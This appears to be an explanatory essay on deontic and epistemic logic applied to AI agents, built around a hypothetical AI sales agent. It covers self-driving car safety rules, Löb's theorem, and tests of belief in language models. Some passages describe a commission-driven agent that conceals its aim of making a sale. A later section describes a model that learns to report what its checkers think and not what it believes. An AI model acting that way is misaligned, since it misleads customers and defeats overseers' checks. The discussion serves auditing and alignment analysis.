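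When other agents are choosing too, Horty compares an agent's options separately for each thing the others might do. In the sales table, disclosing is better than silence by 10 to 4 if j reads the terms, and by 3 to 1 if j ignores them. Disclosing is therefore the only optimal choice, and ⊙[i]d is true, even though one history with silence, h₃, is worth more than one with disclosure, h₂.

We can also use the table to answer the regulator's question. O k is true because j learns about the commission in the best history, but ⊙[i]k is false because disclosing does not guarantee k. The same method shows that j ought to read the terms, and that i and j as a group ought to see to it that k. If i discloses and j ignores the terms, i has still done what it ought to do.

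Reasoning case by case can go wrong when the choice affects how likely each case is. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's notes, passing an exam is worth 6 to a student who slacked and 4 to one who studied, while failing is worth 2 and 0 respectively. Slacking is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails. But if studying raises the chance of passing from 10% to 80%, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking only 2.4. Horty's cases are the simultaneous choices of other agents, so his reasoning relies on STIT's assumption that agents choose independently.

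Horty's logic has a different limitation when agents have to coordinate. Suppose two drivers meet on a one-lane road and avoid a crash only if exactly one of them swerves. Whether a driver does better by swerving or staying depends on what the other does, so neither driver has an obligation to swerve or to stay. After a crash, a driver may say "I ought to have swerved", judging the choice by what the other driver actually did. Horty's ought is forward-looking, so it doesn't support that judgement. This seems right for blame, but a car's designer will want more guidance than "either is optimal". The two drivers have a group obligation to ensure that exactly one of them swerves, but the logic doesn't divide it between them.

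### Safety rules for cars

Horty's theory, dominance act utilitarianism, has been seriously tested on rules for self-driving cars. Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that is supposed to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated four of the six rules into Horty's logic, leaving out two that were too vague. They revised the translation in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021).

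They chose this logic because it separates statements that engineers easily confuse. Let c be the car, let l mean "c changes lanes", and let [c]l mean "c sees to it that l". If the car skids into the next lane, l is true but [c]l is false. ◇[c]l means that the car can change lanes, and ⊙[c]l means that it ought to.

Even the simplest rule, "do not hit someone from behind", has two translations, and neither quite captures it. The first, ⊙[c]¬x, where x is such a collision, requires the car c to guarantee that there is none. This obligation lapses if a collision becomes unavoidable. It also lapses if no action can guarantee safety for the whole period, which must be common in traffic. The second, ⊙[c]¬[c dstit]x, requires only that the car doesn't itself ensure a collision. A car can always meet this requirement, but a tailgating car also meets it as long as the car in front still has some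 chance of getting away.

The first translation of the rule "right-of-way is given, not taken" produced an absurd result. Under it, each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed without right-of-way, meaning that either it stays put or everyone else yields. If a car is sliding on a wet road and will enter the junction whatever it does, "stays put" is false at every available history. Every optimal choice still guarantees "stays put or everyone else yields", so every optimal choice guarantees that everyone else yields. The skidding car therefore ought to make all the other cars give way.

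Shea-Blymyer and Abbas blame their translation for this, not RSS. They replace it with the requirement that the car ought to see to it that, always, if it has not been granted right-of-way, it does not proceed. This repair looks incomplete, because "if not granted, then does not proceed" is equivalent to "granted or does not proceed". If the car can't help proceeding, the same argument obliges it to see to it that it has right-of-way. It would probably work better to require only that the car refrain from ensuring that it takes right-of-way, since a skidding car fulfils that automatically.

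Their main criticism of RSS itself is that it makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve that car. But a car that keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind it to brake, and a third car may then hit the second. Let y be such an accident. The derivation has three steps.

1. [c dstit]y means that c brings the accident about when it need not have happened.
2. [c dstit]¬[c dstit]y means that c refrains from doing so. It picks an option that doesn't guarantee the accident, although another option would have.
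3. RSS, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read it, allows c to refrain from refraining. But the only way to do that is to pick an option that guarantees the accident, so refraining from refraining is logically equivalent to [c dstit]y.

RSS would therefore allow a car to facilitate accidents between others. The logic is correct and the gap in RSS seems real, but the formula doesn't describe the example well. Needless braking makes a crash behind more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the drivers behind might react in time, so [c dstit]y is false. Expressing the worry properly would require an operator for raising the probability of an accident.

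The meaning of another rule, on changing lanes, depends on a few words. The 2020 paper states it as "you should not wait forever for a perfect gap" and translates it as an obligation, so a car must sometimes force its way in. The 2021 version words it as "you do not have to wait forever" and makes it a permission, which is much closer to Mobileye's stated aim of avoiding overcautious driving that blocks traffic.

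The values set in such a model can also create unintended obligations, because ⊙ applies to whatever the optimal choices have in common. If every optimal history also keeps the motor's energy use below some level, the car ought to see to that too, even if nobody considered energy when setting the values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote a model checker that finds the optimal actions in a model of the car and tests whether all of them guarantee a given result. This shows whether the design has the intended obligation, but not whether the car fulfils it. Others have encoded Horty's ought in a proof assistant or applied it to agents that learn from rewards.

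### Obligations under uncertainty

In the miners' puzzle, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, A or B, and nobody knows which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. All ten survive if the rescuer blocks the miners' shaft, and all ten die if the rescuer blocks the other. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water spreads across both shafts and only the lowest miner dies.

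| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft. But the best action is to block whichever shaft, A or B, the miners are in. So if what the rescuer ought to do depends on the actual facts, the rescuer ought to block one of the shafts.

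*A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses the same difficulty using a hidden coin. An agent wins €10 for guessing correctly which side is up, nothing for guessing wrongly, and €5 for not betting. Whichever side is up, one of the two bets is the best action, so the agent knows that it ought to bet. The paper calls this an objective ought and adds a subjective one, which compares two actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. No action then beats the others, because each bet might lose and not betting earns less than the right bet, so the agent has no subjective obligation to bet.

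This gives a sensible answer in the coin case but not in the miners case. Blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A, and worse if they are in B, so all three actions remain optimal. To derive an obligation to block neither, a logic has to take account of how much is at stake in each case. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) does this with Deontic Action Model Logic, which derives the obligation as follows.

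1. The model starts with six worlds. Each combines a shaft, A or B, with a number of survivors, 10, 0 or 9, and the number is also the value of the world.
2. Each action selects the worlds that could result from it. Blocking A selects "in A, 10 saved" and "in B, 0 saved", and blocking neither selects the two worlds with 9 saved.
3. The logic averages the values of the selected worlds that the agent cannot tell apart, giving each the same weight. The averages are 5, 5 and 9.
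4. "The agent ought to do a, given p" is true if the agent can do a, p is true afterwards, and no other available action has a higher average. Blocking neither is the only action that passes.

The equal weights limit the logic. If the rescuer were 95% sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would save 9.5 miners on average and would be the better action. The logic cannot yet represent this, although Cignarale plans to add probabilities. Ties are also a problem. In Horty's gambling case both choices average 5, so by step 4 the agent ought to gamble and also ought to refrain. Cignarale accepts that several such formulas can be true at once, but "may" would be a better reading than "ought".

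Cignarale also applies the logic to an obligation to inform. Alice is about to treat a patient, and Bethany knows that the patient has an allergy that makes the usual drug useless. Alice doesn't know this, so given what she knows, the usual drug has an average value of 50 and the alternative 40. If she knew about the allergy, the values would be 0 and 40. Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to tell her. A sales agent that knows a plan is wrong for a customer is in a similar position to Bethany. But the derivation depends on the formula requiring that Alice end up knowing about the allergy. Without that condition, telling Alice and keeping quiet score the same, because the logic averages over the drugs Alice might give, regardless of which she would choose.

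### Why one agent cannot choose for another

STIT assumes that agents choose independently, meaning that any choice open to one agent is compatible with any combination of choices open to the others. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, call this the signature thesis of the theory. It implies that agent i can see to it that another agent j sees to it that p only when p is already settled.

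To prove this, suppose that [i][j]p is true at some history h, where i and j are different agents. Let h′ be any history through the same moment. We must show that p is true at h′.

1. Let K be the choice that i makes at h, and let L be the choice that j makes at h′.
2. By independence, K and L have at least one history in common. Call it h″.
3. Since [i][j]p is true at h, [j]p is true at every history in K, including h″.
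4. At h″, j makes choice L. So p is true at every history in L.
5. h′ belongs to L, so p is true at h′.

Since h′ could be any history through the moment, p is settled. The result is stronger for the deliberative operator, because [i dstit][j dstit]p can never be true. By the same proof, its truth would require p to be settled, but j can deliberatively see to it that p only if p is not settled.

In the sales case, this means that i cannot see to it that j chooses to read the terms or to buy the plan. Adding time helps only partly. If i now sees to it that j will see to it that p at the next moment, then p will be settled at that moment, because i's choice covers every history through that moment. So i can remove j's alternatives, for example by hiding the cancel button, but i can't guarantee which of several remaining options j takes. This is a reasonable account of forcing someone, but persuasion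 and manipulation usually work on people who still have alternatives, so modeling them requires something besides two nested STIT operators.

The assumption that agents choose independently is also less safe for software than for people. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same input will do the same thing, so a model that treats them as independent agents includes combinations of actions that can't happen. The modeller can treat the copies as one agent or use a logic that doesn't assume independence.

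An agent can also see to something without having been able to prevent it. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) discuss a prisoner who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse, each has seen to it that the execution takes place, because one refusal is enough. But neither alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so if responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome, nobody is responsible for this one. A company that requires two AI agents to approve each sale should decide in advance whether to hold an agent responsible for what it saw to or only for what it could have prevented, in case both approve a bad sale or both reject a good one.

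### Side effects

Because [i]p covers everything that i's choice guarantees, it includes side effects. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) illustrates this with a driver who deliberately crashes a car to claim the insurance. The crash kills a person on the road. The death follows from the driver's choice and would not have happened otherwise, so the driver deliberatively sees to it that the person is dead. Leturc and Bonnet object that the driver deliberately caused the crash but did not deliberately kill anyone.

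Bringing-it-about (BIAT) logics avoid this result. Each world has a list of sets of worlds for each agent i, and "i brings it about that p" is true at a world if the set of all worlds where p holds is on i's list there. The list can include the set of worlds where there is a crash without including the set where someone dies, even if someone dies in every world with a crash. An agent can therefore bring about one thing without bringing about everything that follows from it.

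The drawback is that the modeller has to supply the list. A BIAT logic doesn't explain why the crash is on the driver's list and the death isn't, whereas in STIT the partition into choices determines what an agent sees to. STIT is also useful for questions about consequences. An investigator who asks what harm the driver's action ensured wants the death included, and a regulator who asks what i's insurance sales did to its customers' finances wants the financial consequences included. Leturc and Bonnet keep a STIT-like operator for consequences and add a BIAT-like one, the deliberate-effect operator, for results that an agent intends and knows it is producing.

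### What "can" means in "ought implies can"

Many philosophers hold that an agent has no duty to do what it cannot do. Van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten versions of this principle in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, a paper for the DEON 2020 conference on deontic logic. In the table, Oᵢp means "it ought to be, for agent i, that p". The last column applies seven of the versions to the proposition k, "j learns about the commission", using the four histories of the sales case.

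| "Ought" implies | Formula | Can k be obligatory for i? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Oᵢp → ¬Oᵢ¬p | Yes, unless ¬k is obligatory too |
| Actual possibility | Oᵢp → ◇p | Yes, k is true at h₁ |
| Ability | Oᵢp → ◇[i]p | No, neither of i's choices guarantees k |
| Violability | Oᵢp → ◇¬p | Yes, k is false at h₂ |
| Opportunity | Oᵢp → (◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | Yes, k can still turn out either way |
| Control | Oᵢp → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p) | No, i can prevent k but not guarantee it |
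| Normative ability | Oᵢp → Oᵢ◇[i]p | Only if i ought to be able to guarantee k |

Agent i controls disclosure, d, so d meets all the conditions on what i can do. Horty's "ought" operator implies ability. When there are finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, so if every optimal choice guarantees p, i has a choice that guarantees p. But the operator doesn't imply that i can violate the obligation, since i also "ought" to see to it that two and two make four, which is true whatever i does.

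The ability version is the natural one for assigning blame to i, but under it i has no duty to disclose the commission if a developer ships i without any means of doing so. Normative ability partly fixes this loophole, because i can still have the duty if i ought to have been able to disclose. The developer presumably has the duty to provide that ability, so the model must also include the developer as an agent.

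Ability also becomes less clear when an agent has to act more than once. In an example that Pigozzi and van der Torre take from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. Accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing it 0. Procrastinate can accept and write the review, but won't do both. Possibilists say that Procrastinate ought to accept, since the best available plan begins that way, while actualists say that Procrastinate ought to decline, since the review wouldn't get written. The actualist answer seems the better guide to whether a software agent that often abandons long tasks should take one on. The possibilist answer is more useful for judging the agent afterwards, since it shouldn't escape criticism merely because its failure was predictable.

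None of these versions requires the agent to know which choice would work. In another coin case that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen discuss, guessing correctly wins €10, while guessing wrongly or not betting wins nothing. Objectively, the agent ought to win, and it has a choice that wins, so the ability condition holds. But it cannot knowingly win, because it cannot see the coin. Under their subjective ought, which requires the ability to act knowingly, the agent ought to bet but has no obligation to win. Similarly, a sales agent that cannot tell which plan suits a customer may be able to recommend the right one, but only by luck.

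## Modelling what an agent knows and believes

If agent i sells agent j the wrong plan, a regulator will want to know whether i knew it was wrong. A logic can help only once the modeller has chosen axioms for knowledge (K) and belief (B). Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, describe S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief as the typical choice. Unlike S5, KD45 leaves out axiom T, so beliefs can be false.

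Three more axioms connect the two operators. Van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, give them as follows.

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K p → B p | An agent believes whatever it knows |
| B p → K B p | An agent that believes p knows that it believes p |
| ¬B p → K ¬B p | An agent that does not believe p knows that it does not |

With these links, the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that the agent cannot tell two worlds apart exactly when a chain of belief arrows connects them, where each arrow can be followed in either direction. In the original sales model, j's belief arrows connect w₁ with w₂ and w₃ with w₄, which are the two groups in the Kⱼ column.

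### Wrongly thinking that you know

Of the standard axioms for knowledge, philosophers most dispute axiom 5, known as negative introspection, which requires an agent that doesn't know p to know that it doesn't. A customer who has just heard a good sales talk may well say "I know this plan suits me" when it doesn't, a mistake that the standard axioms make impossible.

1. Suppose that j believes Kⱼ s, although s is false.
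2. Only truths can be known, so ¬Kⱼ s is true.
3. By axiom 5, j knows ¬Kⱼ s, and therefore believes it.
4. So j believes both Kⱼ s and ¬Kⱼ s, which contradicts axiom D.

So in the sales model, j believes s at w₄ but cannot believe Kⱼ s there. This is odd, because someone about to sign a contract would usually believe that they know s.

Robert Stalnaker, whose *On logics of knowledge and belief* (2016) surveys the formal relations between the two notions, uses a strong notion of belief that satisfies B p → B K p. On this view, being convinced of something means believing that you know it. Adding this principle to S5 and the linking axioms has the unacceptable consequence that every belief is true, because B p then implies B K p, which implies K p by the argument above. Stalnaker keeps the principle and gives up axiom 5.

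Knowledge then follows the weaker logic S4.2, which has T, 4 and the axiom ¬K¬K p → K¬K¬p. The extra axiom corresponds to the condition that if arrows lead from one world to two others, some world is reachable from both. Leturc and Bonnet also choose S4.2 for knowledge, with KD45 for belief and the same three links.

The sales model needs only one change, deleting the Kⱼ arrow from w₃ to w₄. At w₃, where the plan is good, j now knows s. At w₄, j doesn't know s, because w₄ still has a Kⱼ arrow to itself and s is false there. But j's only belief arrow from w₄ leads to w₃, so the customer wrongly believes both that the plan is good (s) and that they know it is (Kⱼ s).

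The drawback is that j now counts as knowing at w₃ that the plan is suitable, based on a sales talk that i would have given anyway. A modeller who thinks that a lucky true belief isn't knowledge can add a fifth world, where the plan is good and the talk is reliable, and make j's belief arrows from w₃ and w₄ point to it. If the modeller also restores the knowledge arrow from w₃ to w₄, j's belief at w₃ is true but isn't knowledge.

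S5 is often the right choice for software. Computer scientists describe a distributed system by its global state, which consists of the local states of all its components. A component knows p if p is true in every possible global state that gives it the same local state. The global states can be divided into groups according to the component's local state, so axiom 5 holds even if the component cannot reflect on its own knowledge. If i is a program with a database, Kᵢ p means that i's data is enough to establish p, which is what an auditor reading the logs wants to know. The auditor has to include global states where the database is wrong, because otherwise i will count as knowing whatever its records contain.

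### What j believes about i's intentions

Suppose j takes i for a neutral adviser and so believes that i does not intend a sale. Let m stand for "j buys the premium plan" and Iᵢ m for "i intends that m". Then j believes ¬Iᵢ m. The Iᵢ arrows lead to the worlds where i's aims are fulfilled.

| World | i's aim | m (j buys) | Iᵢ arrows to | Bⱼ arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | to make a sale | true | x₁ | x₃, x₄ |
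| x₂ | to make a sale | false | x₁ | x₃, x₄ |
| x₃ | only to inform | true | x₃, x₄ | x₃, x₄ |
| x₄ | only to inform | false | x₃, x₄ | x₃, x₄ |

The actual world is x₂, where i wants a sale and hasn't made one. We check the formula Bⱼ ¬Iᵢ m from the inside out. The proposition m is true at x₁ and x₃. Every Iᵢ arrow from x₁ and x₂ ends at x₁, so Iᵢ m is true at those two worlds and ¬Iᵢ m is true at the others. Every Bⱼ arrow from x₂ ends at x₃ or x₄, so Bⱼ ¬Iᵢ m is true at x₂. Since Iᵢ m is also true at x₂, j's belief that i doesn't want a sale is false.

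The position of the "not" changes the meaning. ¬Bⱼ Iᵢ m means only that j doesn't believe that i is after a sale, which is also true of a suspicious customer who hasn't decided whether i is after one. Bⱼ Iᵢ ¬m means that j thinks i is trying to prevent a sale, which is false here. By axiom D, Bⱼ ¬Iᵢ m implies ¬Bⱼ Iᵢ m, but not the other way round. Leturc and Bonnet require only a lack of knowledge, ¬Kⱼ, for an intention to count as concealed, so their condition also covers the suspicious customer.

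In this model, i must know what j thinks of it, because j has the same belief at all four worlds. This is a result of the model's small size, and it would be a mistake to report it as a finding about i. To leave i uncertain, the modeller adds a world x₅ that resembles x₂ except that j has seen through the sales talk and does not believe ¬Iᵢ m, and draws Kᵢ arrows between x₂ and x₅. Then Kᵢ Bⱼ ¬Iᵢ m is false at x₂.

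### Agents that believe every consequence

Every belief operator in this family has a serious defect called logical omniscience. Belief obeys the same inheritance principle as obligation, so agents believe every consequence of their beliefs, including every logical truth.

Suppose the premium plan costs £30 a month for 24 months, plus a £50 set-up fee, and j has read these terms. Let c be "the plan costs more than £750 in total". The total is £770, so c is true at every world where the terms are as stated, and j believes c whether or not j has added up the cost. The same reasoning implies that anyone who knows a very large number also knows its prime factors, even if no computer can find them.

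Omniscience makes a model less reliable for showing what a real agent knows than for showing what it doesn't know. If i doesn't know p in the model, then p doesn't follow from i's information, and a real agent with the same information can't know p either. So the logic can reliably show that a rival company can't learn j's address from intercepted messages. But if i knows p in the model, the real i may never have worked it out. A regulator who uses such a model to argue "i had the usage data, so i knew the plan was wrong" has shown only that the data implied it. Similarly, a company can formally satisfy a rule that requires j to know the total price by giving j a formula from which the price is hard to work out. For belief, even conclusions about what an agent doesn't believe are unreliable, since real agents can mistakenly believe things that don't follow from their information.

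The best-known repair adds an awareness function, which gives the set of formulas that each agent is aware of at each world, as Leturc and Bonnet explain. The agent explicitly believes p if B p is true and p is in that set. If c isn't in j's set at the actual world, j believes c only implicitly. A disclosure rule can require explicit belief instead.

Modellers commonly fill in the list in one of two ways, which capture different failings. They can include every formula built from a chosen vocabulary. This suits a customer who has never considered that i might earn a commission, but j still believes all the consequences that can be stated in that vocabulary, including the total price. Alternatively, they can include only what the agent can work out in the time available, which deals with the arithmetic but requires a theory of how the agent calculates. Either way, the logic doesn't explain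 why an agent overlooked something. Chesñevar and colleagues describe recent work that combines awareness with structured arguments. This seems a promising source for the list, since an agent that has built an argument for c has a reason to believe it.

### Löb's theorem and self-trust

An omniscient agent also gets into trouble if it reasons about its own reliability. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal proof that has a version for belief. In this version, a reasoner that believes "if I believe p, then p" ends up believing p, provided it believes every theorem of its own logic, satisfies axioms K and 4, and can form sentences about its own beliefs. The proof uses the last condition to construct, for any p, a sentence L that the reasoner believes to be equivalent to "if I believe L, then p".

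| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B(L → (B L → p)) | Half of the equivalence |
| 2 | B L → (B B L → B p) | Step 1 and axiom K, twice |
| 3 | B L → B B L | Axiom 4 |
| 4 | B L → B p | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | B(B L → B p) | The reasoner can follow steps 1 to 4 itself |
| 6 | B(B p → p) | Assumption: the reasoner trusts itself about p |
| 7 | B(B L → p) | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | B L | Step 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
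| 9 | B p | Steps 4 and 8 |

The derivation works for any p. If p is a contradiction, the assumption at step 6 amounts to "I don't believe any contradictions", and a reasoner that believes this about itself ends up believing a contradiction.

An agent that satisfies KD45 always believes B p → p. If it believes p, it also believes B p → p, which follows from p. If it doesn't believe p, then by axiom 5 it believes ¬B p, and B p → p follows from that. If such an agent could also form the sentence L, it would believe everything, which contradicts axiom D. KD45 is consistent only because its usual language has no sentences like L. Earlier paradoxes had led researchers to treat belief as a modal operator instead of a predicate of sentences, but Perlis's *Languages with Self-Reference II* shows more generally that modal logics are no safer once they have the same power of self-reference.

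The theorem matters for an agent that acts on proofs. Suppose i recommends a plan only after proving that it is suitable, and has to decide whether to install a new version of itself that follows the same rule with the same proof system. To approve the new version once and for all, i would like to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, i can prove "if p is provable, then p" only for those p that it can already prove. So i can't guarantee the conclusions of proofs it hasn't yet found, even though those proofs would use its own proof system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

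One way around this problem is to let i check each proof as it arrives. Once i has checked a proof of p, it has proved p itself and doesn't need any principle about the new version's reliability. But i then has to keep supervising the new version. Another way is to give the new version a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. Every generation then has to be weaker than the one before. A third way is to use probability instead of proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later estimates, without ever being certain of them.

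Checking the proofs looks like the best option for any system that people are likely to build soon. Mathematicians do roughly the same with proof assistants, which they trust because of experience and a small, well-studied core, not because the program has certified itself. The obstacle also applies only to agents that meet the conditions of Löb's theorem. An agent that runs on a language model doesn't believe every consequence of its beliefs, so we can't use the theorem to predict what happens when such an agent says that it trusts itself.

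### What it means for a network to believe something

In the sales model, we stipulated what j believes. If i runs on a trained neural network, its beliefs are not stipulated, so the modeller needs a test for them. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one in 2023, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates it. An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would act differently if it observed that p is false. Ward and colleagues call this acceptance, to avoid making claims about a machine's mind.

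We apply the test to s, "the plan suits j", by running i on the same chat three times and changing only what we tell it about the plan. The table shows two possible agents.

| What i is told | A responsive agent recommends | A commission-driven agent recommends |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | premium | premium |
| the plan suits j | premium | premium |
| the plan does not suit j | basic | premium |
| Result | accepts s | belief about s cannot be identified |

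Anyone who can control an agent's inputs can run this test. It also ensures that no agent accepts both p and ¬p, because an agent that acted as if it had observed each of them would not be distinguishing between them. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) used the same basic idea earlier. It counted a system as appearing to believe a statement if the system acts as if the statement were true, and looked for consistent answers to paraphrases ("Is an eagle a type of bird?") and correct answers to questions about what follows ("Do eagles have feathers?"). On that account, belief comes in degrees.

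The right-hand column shows a weakness. The commission-driven agent recommends the premium plan whatever it is told, so a regulator cannot infer from its recommendations what it thinks of the plan, even though this is the agent the regulator most wants to ask about. The regulator could look at other behaviour, such as how i estimates the chance that j will cancel, but must then decide which behaviour counts.

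If acceptance is treated as belief, an agent can also count as believing something it is unsure of. Suppose the premium plan suits only customers who both travel often (t) and stream a lot of video (v), and i thinks each is 50% likely. Agent i sells the plan outright if it learns that both are true, drops the subject if it learns that either is false, and otherwise offers a free trial. When told nothing, i offers the trial, and it would do the same if it learned only that t is true. It therefore acts as though it had observed t, and would act differently if it learned that t was false, so it accepts t despite thinking it only 50% likely. It accepts v for the same reason. But it doesn't accept t ∧ v, because it would sell the plan outright if it learned that both were true. In KD45, an agent that believes t and believes v also believes t ∧ v, so a modeller who copies accepted statements into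 a KD45 model would give i a belief that its behaviour contradicts.

Another worry is that an agent can act as though p without believing p. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes belief from other mental representations by its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. If i is instructed to play an enthusiastic adviser who thinks the premium plan is perfect for everyone, it may pass the test for s while playing a part.

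Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that behaviour is poor evidence for language models in general. With a person, you can offer a dollar if p or a dollar if q and see which bet they take, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. They also wrote that these models don't plan over long periods, which was fair in 2024 but isn't now that models carry out long tasks as agents. They recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, that is, some internal mark that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true and that helps to determine its output. They set four standards for such a representation:

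- accuracy, so that it mostly matches the facts;
- coherence, so that it respects logical relations between sentences;
- uniformity, so that it works the same way across subjects;
- use, so that the model relies on it in producing answers.

Researchers usually look for a network's beliefs with a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's internal activity and predicts whether the network represents a sentence as true. Of the four requirements, the most important seems to be that the network uses the information, because a probe can pick up information that is present in the network but has no effect on what it does.

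Herrmann and Levinstein also answer the objection that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. They argue that this objection confuses what a system was trained for with how it succeeds. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but we track the truth in many areas because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce.

Asking a model what it believes may not give a reliable answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a finding that the degrees of confidence models report break basic axioms of probability. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training a model to report its beliefs honestly is difficult too. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model with probabilities, so an agent that thinks a proposition is 50% likely doesn't count as being sure of it. They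 define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model. Their example is an AI that learns from an engineer's verdicts to label computer code as correct or incorrect.

1. During training, all the engineer's verdicts are right.
2. "Give the label you think is correct" and "give the label the engineer would give" therefore earn exactly the same reward.
3. Later the AI meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, and the two policies give different answers.
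4. If the training method has no preference between agents that perform equally well, it may have produced either one.

So no method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable agent gives the engineer's answer instead of its own. The theorem doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unlikely, and it doesn't rule out methods that use evidence from inside the network. But a sales agent that has passed every suitability check may have learned to report what the checkers think instead of what it believes.

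Even so, talk of belief may help predict what a model will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's different outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs. Early models weren't coherent enough to fit well, but highly capable ones are. The paper grants that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. An auditor probably needs only the predictive sense of belief. In that sense, Bᵢ s summarises a pattern in i's behaviour, and the auditor should check that the pattern holds in the kind of conversation being audited.

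### Testing whether models keep belief and fact apart

A language model has to keep track of what people believe, whether or not it has beliefs itself. For example, a sales agent has to distinguish "the plan covers calls abroad" from "customer j believes that the plan covers calls abroad", especially when that belief is false.

The best-known test is KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Suzgun, Gur, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) ran it on 24 models in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The options are yes, no and undeterminable, and the right answer is always yes. When X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. A model that answers "no" because X is false is reasoning as if belief satisfied axiom T.

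According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards judged true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models were right on 95% of false beliefs in the third person ("Mary believes that …") but only 62.6% in the first person. This gap is hard to explain by a lack of factual knowledge or of any grasp of false belief. It seems more likely that the models try to correct a user who says something false.

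Nguyen and Salim (2026) support this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They put the same question to 10 open-weight models using 1,000 statements, half of them false, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The wording made a large difference to the models' answers.

| Wording | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
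| "I vaguely remember that …" | +50 points |
| "I am certain that …" | +49 points |
| "I believe that …" | +28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that …" | −14 points |

The reversal in the last row fits the explanation, because doubt is the right attitude to a false claim. The five largest models handled false claims well when the user stated 0% to 80% confidence, but their accuracy on these claims dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user stated 100%.

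Nguyen and Salim then examined a sample of the models' written reasoning and found that about 43% of responses mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, while the other responses were right 75.8% of the time. To test whether the checking caused the errors, they added an instruction that forbade it. Average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". An instruction that required fact-checking lowered it to 37.2%.

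So most of the failure comes from answering the wrong question, though almost a fifth of the answers were still wrong with the best instruction. Reducing the models' attention to the claim while they answered helped less. It raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B but did little in the other nine models. The tests included no closed frontier models and used only single exchanges, so the size of the effect in the strongest current systems is unknown.

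This could easily spoil an audit. Suppose a company uses a language model to read chats and record what each customer believes, so that someone can fill in the Bⱼ arrows. A model that fact-checks by default will tend to leave out the false beliefs, which are the ones that matter in deciding whether i misled anybody. The company should tell the model not to judge the claims, then test it on false ones.

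Harder tests require models to infer unstated beliefs. In the classic false-belief task, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the question is where the character will look for it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models respond to what a character has seen, but less reliably than people, and that small changes to the story can lead them to answer wrongly. Researchers also dispute whether the task measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

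One response is to require consistency. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a strict score that a model earns only by answering every version of a question correctly, such as what a person believes and which people could answer a given question. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now. The strict score is the relevant one for a sales agent because the agent has to use the same fact about j at several points in a conversation.

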